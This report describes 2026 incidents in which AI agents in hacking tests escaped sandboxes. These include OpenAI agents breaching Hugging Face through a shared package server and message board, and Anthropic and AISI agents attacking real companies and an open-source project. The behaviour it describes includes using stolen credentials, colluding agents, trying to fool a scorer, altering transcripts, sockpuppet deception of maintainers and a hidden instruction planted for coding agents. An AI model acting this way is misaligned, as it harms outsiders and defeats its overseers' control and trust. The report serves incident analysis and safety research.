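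Agents more often leave resources unused. In RSIGym's main experiments, the six research agents spent between 6.5 and 83.3 per cent of their total allocations. Most agents in PostTrainBench stopped well before their ten-hour limit, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before reaching ten. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs that each ended with more than half of the money for model queries unspent. In one, the agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

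## OpenAI's agents, the shared package server and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked them to attack only practice targets. Its staff had a warning two weeks before the intrusion but, unlike the RSIGym researchers, let the run continue.

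Both companies have published detailed accounts. Most of the chronology comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which reconstructs events from April to July. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems.

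### The hacking test and the package server

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task names a software vulnerability that the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions allow the agent to exploit only the named vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability.

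Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent had its own container without direct internet access. It installed software packages through JFrog Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran on its internal network to fetch them from outside. Many containers shared the same server and credential. Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see what others had downloaded.

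### Blocked tasks and notes in May

Agents began to misuse Artifactory during training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent needed data for a task from several Google Drive links that it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent searched for a solution for a long time and then tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server.

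On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The shared credential let the agents write to the server, so they didn't have to break into anything.

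By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that made Artifactory pass their requests on to outside addresses, which gave them internet access. On the same day, other agents reached the internet through a different service, a cache for web pages. They found six publicly exposed tokens of Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's servers. Agents were using other people's accounts more than six weeks before the main intrusion. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around this time, but OpenAI doesn't report any response.

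### An alert, an outage and a repair

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens. They then installed plug-ins that let them run commands on the server.

OpenAI's monitoring detected a scan of the internal network the next day. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. But the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

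OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. A network scan during a hacking test may have looked normal. But the responders had recognised the message board, and more than a week later the leaders in charge of incident response, who might have seen its importance, still didn't know about it.

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable. While restoring it, responders found the plug-ins and an unauthorised user account, and took the server offline. They replaced it with a fresh copy, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

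The repair held for only a few hours. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and at 00:06 agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had fixed specific flaws, but every sandbox could still contact a server that had outbound access, so another flaw in that server could again give agents internet access.

### A new message board

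The rebuild had erased all the old messages. On 8 July, agents created a new board on Artifactory by writing messages in folder names. According to OpenAI, the research model had been in training while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. It may therefore have learned during training that Artifactory was worth trying.

OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01, while Wijk and colleagues put it at about 23:00. Both times are probably right, because OpenAI seems to have counted an early test folder as an entry. The agent that founded the board discovered that it could create folders about seven hours before it posted its first message.

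That agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned one another work and agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically.

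Agents also shared access through the board. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory. A customer of the cloud company Modal was hosting CyberGym, a similar benchmark, in a container that didn't require a login, and agents took over that container too. In a public archive, they found the credentials for a storage account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1.

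### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's workers (the machines that process datasets) return internal files, including credentials for the company's production systems. That afternoon, another agent got a worker to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. In all, agents ran code on 41 workers.

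About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the board, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in these experiments. The rest may never have found the board, so the high rate doesn't mean that nearly every agent OpenAI tested would attack another company.

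At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, but don't know which one. That night, the remaining agents connected the Modal container to Hugging Face's internal network, and shortly after midnight they downloaded private source code. One agent changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

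### How the two companies recognised the incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion through its detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, after several signals together pointed to a break-in. To work out what had happened, the company had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the logs for containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines and finished in hours what it estimates would usually take days. Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble with filters at OpenAI until that company gave them a model version without the filters.

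When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent system but not whose it was. It considered that the system might have used a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules, or a downloadable model without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift towards AI-led hacking. It was reasonable to suspect criminals using their own agent based on Hugging Face's logs, because the prompts and reasoning that showed otherwise were in OpenAI's records.

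OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a new alert about unusual activity on Artifactory led OpenAI to start shutting down its ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In its investigation, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

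OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. It made this public on 21 July.

### What the agents used, and for what

The agents used at least five computing resources without permission:

| Resource | Who owned or paid for it | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artifactory package server | OpenAI | Message board, file transfer and route to the internet |
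| 41 dataset workers | Hugging Face | Running commands and collecting credentials and private data |
| Container hosted on Modal | A customer of Modal | Relay to the internet and base for the attack |
| Storage account at Organization 1 | A user of that company | Keeping attack files, stolen credentials and results |
| Load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among servers | OpenAI, in its own cloud account | Not stated; they may have exposed internal test systems to the internet |

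The agents may have used the package server for downloads, but not for any of the purposes in the table. The harm can spread to people who had no connection with the test, such as the owners of the Modal container and the storage account.

The list suggests that the agents used these resources to pass their tests rather than for other gain. None of the accounts mentions cryptomining, selling access or trying to run other AI models on the hijacked machines. The agents probably could have done these things, because they held Hugging Face's cloud credentials and had shown that they could start new containers in its systems. The large private files that OpenAI reports they copied came from CyberGym, which shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

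The attack on OpenAI's own systems supports this more directly. On 9 July, agents began trying to replace a trusted copy of a test program in Artifactory with a version they controlled. According to OpenAI, they wanted the test system to load that version so that they could complete their task. They succeeded in replacing the copy, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran their version.

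The load balancers fit the argument less well. Agents created them on 19 July, the day agents broke out of an Artifactory container and took over the group of machines around it. Agents from a second unreleased model had recovered key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to become administrators again. OpenAI treats these events as separate from the Hugging Face attack and doesn't say why the agents created the load balancers. Agents also took control of a test machine and captured its flag that day, so the wider break-in may also have been aimed at completing the test.

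The machine time was probably worth little. If the agents had fully occupied all 41 workers from their first command on 11 July until Hugging Face's last recorded action on 13 July, they would have used about 1,900 worker-hours. At the GPU price of $3.49 per hour from the earlier example, that comes to about $6,600, and machines that process datasets usually cost less than GPUs. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model queries to analyse what the agents had done. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and advise its users to change their access tokens.

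The agents gathered more than any one test required. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases and messaging platform, along with dozens of keys for other companies' services. Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 66 of them expressed a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials. This is much better evidence for resource-seeking than anything in ROME's case, because the agents wrote down why access would be useful. However, they still described using it to help with their own tests or those of other agents.

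It is unclear whether anyone is legally responsible for a hijack that nobody ordered. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why OpenAI hasn't faced charges under the main US anti-hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet. The comparison is imperfect because Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline. Negligence would be easier to argue than intent, particularly after the alert of 27 June.

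### What the agents hoped to find

Within hours of founding the new board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could cheat by producing the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the named vulnerability.

As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check in place, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. The agents instead spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, tamper with their transcripts and learn how the scoring worked. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier runs, and some thought part of the scoring system ran there.

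Hugging Face came to a slightly different conclusion. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, the company says the agent was trying to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own". OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. In Wijk and colleagues' sample of 100, 97 agents sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts. The main goal was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

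Wijk and colleagues' view deserves more weight because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive largely from commands. Many of the agents also believed that their tasks had no solution to steal. The figures are rough, though, because an AI model did the sorting, the investigators had no time to check it closely, and an agent could use a record of an earlier run either to find a solution or to learn how it would be scored. For people designing such tests, keeping solutions offline would remove one reason for an attack, but an agent that wants to know how it will be scored would still have a reason to look.

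Some agents recognized that the attack broke the rules, whereas ignorance of the rules might explain the Opus 5 case. One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did refuse to take part, calling the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Ethical concerns also stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access.

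Other agents influenced the decision to join. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 25 had been assigned or had taken on part of the work, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, and its peers urged it to go ahead.

For an agent that arrived late, the board resembled prompt injection, because the agent found text from strangers on a server and followed it. But other OpenAI agents had written the text, not an outsider, and the model had learned in training that collaborating with other agents is useful. The case therefore still belongs with agents that act beyond their instructions, although many of them were following instructions from one another.

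### Causes in the tasks and in training

The first cause OpenAI gives is impossible tasks. No model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that agents went to the board for help when they were stuck.

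It doesn't show how many tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved through the named vulnerability. If that is right, models have at some point correctly answered about 70 to 160 tasks that had no legitimate solution. The estimate may be too high, but the scoring apparently didn't check how an agent obtained its flag, so some of those answers may have come from earlier cheating that nobody noticed.

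OpenAI also found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and join the board. Some were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can use. The obvious explanation is that an agent that keeps working on a hopeless task for days has more time to try forbidden routes. The result doesn't show that an agent becomes less honest as it reasons for longer.

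Training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a way into the environment where the original was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, which the website had no setting for. It found that its browser had excessive permissions, gained full control of the machine and changed the time. Unlike ROME's mining, these forbidden steps produced the correct result, so training would reinforce them reliably.

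OpenAI reports that probing beyond the permitted limits became more common over part of one training run that contributed to the research model. Alibaba's account has no comparable evidence. In the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI doesn't compare the model with one trained without these rewards, so it can't say how much they contributed to the later attack.

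The behaviour behind the July attack had been visible for two months. According to OpenAI's own chronology, agents working on ordinary tasks in May left notes, used exposed tokens and found routes to the internet, through two different services. Models from other companies have also entered real systems during tests. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may be true of the full chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and the scale of the attack was unusual.

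### Hugging Face's record of the attack

Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the hijacked Modal container and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals:

| Date | Actions recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
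| 13 July | 1,130 |

The count begins two days before the break-in at Hugging Face because it includes the work on the container. The first entry is from 02:28 on 9 July, six hours before OpenAI says the agents first ran code in the container. The earliest entries may be answers submitted to the benchmark in the container, since Hugging Face says the logs include such submissions.

The company describes a single agent driven by several OpenAI models, while Wijk and colleagues count about 700 attackers. Both descriptions can refer to the same events, because agents that share credentials and notes can look like one persistent intruder to the victim, even when each starts from scratch and stops after a while.

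The accounts of what the agents took also differ. Hugging Face's first disclosure, published while the company was still assessing the damage, mentions several credentials. OpenAI later listed many more, as well as four private code repositories. The passages on customer data quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* say that the agents accessed test solutions in five datasets, but the version Schneier reproduces says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the tests.

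Most of the 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face says a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses, which included unsafe processing of uploaded datasets, overly broad access and credentials that stayed valid for too long. The number of attempts was new, and it hid the successful ones among thousands of failures. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that exposed service credentials enabled most of the attack and that the remedies are old.

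This is a fair description of the break-in at Hugging Face, but it understates what happened at OpenAI, where the agents used flaws in Artifactory that its developer, JFrog, hadn't known about. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, although the agents may not have used all of them. Updating the server could not have stopped an attack through a flaw that had no fix yet. Removing its internet access would have made such a flaw much less useful.

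### What the outside review could not check

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. They estimate that this material covers just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in their analysis.

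OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the notes in May, the origin of the behaviour in training, the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, and OpenAI's safeguards and handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly because they wanted companies to stay willing to invite outsiders.

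The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise it. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was describing. They found no case of deliberate deception but can't rule it out.

Some of the transcripts are also unreliable. In at least 96 of them, agents had altered the record of their own tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the machine ran. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They saw no sign of more skilful tampering, but it would have been harder to detect.

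The two published investigations support only parts of OpenAI's account. Hugging Face's logs and the agents' transcripts independently confirm the main events of 9 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues also conclude that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI is the only source of published evidence about the rewards in training, the decision on 27 June and the purpose of the load balancers.

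## Agents that entered real systems during tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar cases. On the second day of the search, it identified three organisations that Claude models had broken into, apparently without anyone noticing. Four days later, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, caught agents attacking strangers from its own machines. OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet, but the agents in the Anthropic and AISI tests already had internet access, which AISI had provided intentionally and Anthropic had not.

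### Three breaches at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs had led to a break-in, four of them at the same organisation, and the earliest was in April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected the intrusions.

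In each run, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. The testing firm Irregular supplied the environments. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off its usual misuse filters and monitoring, though the models still had their ordinary safety training.

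In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

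Anthropic's explanation is not quite consistent. Its general discussion attributes the continued attacks to the model's assumption that the real company was part of the challenge, but its account of the incident describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. The other two look worse, because the model recognised that the system was real and attacked it without giving any justification.

In the second exercise, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, found a document with instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. The agent expected the company's machines to install anything published under that name, so it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

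To publish anything, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It found no free number and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but all failed. It eventually found a free email provider that let it register. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how the agent tried to get the money, but seeking funds nobody gave it is the behaviour that many people read into ROME's mining.

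PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials to the agent, which used them to get further into the company's systems. The agent had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

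Early in the run, Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet, in which case publishing the package would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections and because the date on the machines was 2026. The organisations and the date were both genuine. When automated scanners began to install the package, the agent treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

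In the third exercise, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 other targets online. It broke into one company's web application using well-known methods. It later found that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and stopped.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, which Anthropic sees as a hint of progress. But each model faced a different exercise with different clues, and the newest scanned thousands of strangers' systems and broke into one before stopping. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

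It also describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. This is persuasive for the beginning of each run, because an agent told to attack a simulated network, and told that it can't reach anything else, will naturally attack what it finds. It is much less persuasive for what happened after Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company or Mythos 5 had started looking for money and phone numbers. Anthropic concedes that the effort Mythos 5 put into publishing the package fell short of the behaviour it wants from a model.

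### What "misconfigured" meant

Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the test machines had internet access to make the results realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and had different expectations. If so, "misconfigured" mostly means that one side chose a setting the other didn't know about.

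Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* leaves some doubt about this. The firm writes that the access was unintentional in these cases, but also that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet.

According to Irregular, the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular's staff normally check that an invented company name doesn't belong to a real company, but they missed a little-known domain with the same name. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the agent should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs agents stayed inside the simulation. In a handful of runs, they targeted the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. One agent strayed to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that somebody had posted there publicly.

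If Irregular had chosen a name that didn't clash, one company would have been spared, but the other two breaches could still have happened. According to Anthropic, the malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets occurred in other exercises. In all three cases, the agent had internet access, contrary to its prompt.

Irregular argues that the incident shows little about any particular model, because the real site had such poor security that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a reasonable point about ability, but it doesn't show which models would attack a site they had reason to think was real. Irregular also sells test environments, so it has an interest in treating the incident as a fault in the set-up.

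Irregular reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 1 in 23,500. Both figures are poor measures of how readily an agent attacks outsiders, because they include many runs in which nothing led the agent towards a real system. The number of times each model ran the exercise with the clashing name would be a much better denominator, but Irregular doesn't publish it.

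The small share of bad runs helps explain why nobody noticed for months. Logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and Irregular found that existing monitoring tools flag most of the permitted ones too. A reviewer has to know which addresses belong to the simulation to spot an attack that went outside it.

### Other developers with the same problem

The same name also misled an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that the model had exploited a real website during an exercise that was supposed to be offline. The model got in through a basic security flaw, then found credentials for the site and used them to operate it. Here too, the prompt had ruled out internet access. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data.

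*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites further disclosures by Meta and Google. Meta's disclosure concerned an outside party's hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1, and Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Irregular states that a few of its customers were affected, and that the disclosures after Anthropic's stem from the same underlying issue. The disclosures may therefore share one testing fault, but they involve models from several developers that attacked real systems when the test let them, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to one developer's training.

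### AISI's tests with the internet left on

AISI tests the most advanced models, often before their public release, partly to learn how much they could help a criminal hacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Seven models completed a total of 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters, known as cyber classifiers.

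The agents had to get through three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks they were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It didn't specify what they could do with the internet connection.

AISI found actions that went beyond the test in 10 of the 122 runs (8 per cent). It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one long series of actions by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the number of actions is less informative than the number of runs.

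On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff investigated and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. But agents had been going beyond the test since 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. The alert came from general network monitoring, which the agent triggered only because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website where the project's developers share their code.

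AISI then checked its older tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The attack on an open-source project

Willison (2026) reproduces a 34.5-hour timeline of the worst run. Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with the exercise and found a project that it mistook for part of the exercise. It decided on a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that the real target will later install. The agent created an account and submitted its malicious code as a fix for a crash. One of the people who maintain the project would have to approve the change before it took effect.

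The agent then tried to get that approval. It wrote to both maintainers under invented names and sent files through a transfer service. It also posted a bug report with a hidden instruction for any coding agent that read it, and left the next agent a fake automated notice that the change had already been approved.

A member of the public grew suspicious, ran the code in an isolated environment and warned publicly that it was malware. The agent denied this. Posing as another person on a second account, it said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it timed the second account's comment to look like independent feedback. According to AISI, the agent also edited its earlier activity to appear harmless and considered starting again with a new identity.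 The maintainer refused the change.

AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, though only the caution of two people prevented a worse result. The agent briefly controlled a stranger's machine, but this was an isolated environment set up for testing the agent's code, so it is a trivial case of hijacking computing resources. The deception is more serious, because nobody had asked for it and the agent kept it up for hours against people who had nothing to do with the test.

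Some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. One agent posted messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol took a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public view and used it to check whether a machine in the range was contacting GitHub. It also registered accounts with outside services and, in its second unsanctioned action, connected a server holding attack code to the public internet, although the arrangement didn't work. The exchange on GitHub was public and involved models from rival companies, unlike the one on the message board at OpenAI.

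### How much the set-up explains

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it appear that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. Impossible tasks similarly led OpenAI's agents to their message board. But AISI reports that some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole cause.

Willison was surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions on the network, and found the attacks entirely unsurprising given that AISI had also removed the classifiers. AISI accepts much of this criticism. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct by agents "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the person never wanted.

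The open connection made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why only some models attacked. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs (3 per cent), taking two unsanctioned actions in that run. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their combined 44 runs.

If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos 5's true rate under these conditions would be 11 to 35 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because some agents used accounts and messages that others had left, and Sol's only bad run relied on another agent's token, so the runs were not fully independent. The runs also combine two test ranges, and correct prompts with faulty ones.

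After its own incidents, Anthropic suggested that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in scope. AISI's case makes that doubtful, because its prompt did list the permitted networks. However, a list of forbidden systems can't name every third party on the internet, and AISI had given no rule against deceiving people. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

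AISI stresses that its test conditions differ from public use of these models. This is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has classifiers, but it is less reassuring for Mythos 5. iTnews notes that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Its customers have therefore been working without one of the protections that AISI removed for its test.

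### Whether the agent took real people for simulated ones

AISI couldn't tell at first whether its agent had mistaken its victims for part of an exercise or recognized that they were real. These possibilities pose different problems. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tried to find out which was true by replaying the worst run.

The researchers shortened the record, as a harness does in a long run, to a summary that ended just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "persona" for a real person, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test, or that the internet was real. They let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses to its commands, so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked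 the model what it thought of the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" on top of the 16 additions. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 samples, which they find concerning. The prohibition stopped the attack in the other 22, whereas no amount of evidence that the victim was real had made a difference. This fits the earlier finding that research agents rarely cheat when their instructions forbid it. It also suggests that the agent responded more to rules than to the harm it would cause.

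Most of the other models had a similar gap between their answers and their actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

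Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour of Mythos 5 "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model arrives at whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent in the project's folder as evidence that the maintainer was fictional, although many human developers have such files. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the project was the solution. Some answers cited the date 2026, as the same model had done before it published the malicious package.

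All of Mythos 5's bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model wasn't sincerely mistaken, because the maintainer was real, and it is easier to argue badly for a false conclusion than for a true one. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The strongest evidence is that the model's answers didn't match its actions. If it had sincerely believed the maintainer was simulated, it would have said so when asked.

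Every replay started when the agent had already planned its attack and was about to carry it out, so the experiment tested only whether the agent would stop, not whether an agent with the same information would have begun. The researchers hypothesise that training favours reasoning that allows a task to be completed, but they had no access to details of Anthropic's training.

OpenAI also found signs that agents believed they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic from ordinary use. An agent that makes this mistake could do damage in real work as well as in tests. The mistake also makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Anthropic's analysis found that the program it uses to review transcripts would probably have missed one of the Mythos 5 incidents, because the agent's reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

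*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on containing such tests, argues that if the people running a test don't reliably enforce its scope and limit outbound access, the distinction between a simulated and a real target may mean little to the agent in practice. The paper treats the companies' accounts as preliminary, which is sensible for claims about what a model believed. Its conclusion doesn't depend on those accounts, though, because blocking a connection protects outsiders whatever the agent believes.

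### Simulated attacks by newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether Mythos 5 was an isolated case. Each exercise had a permitted target, and each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Another AI model simulated the network and the internet. The researchers counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

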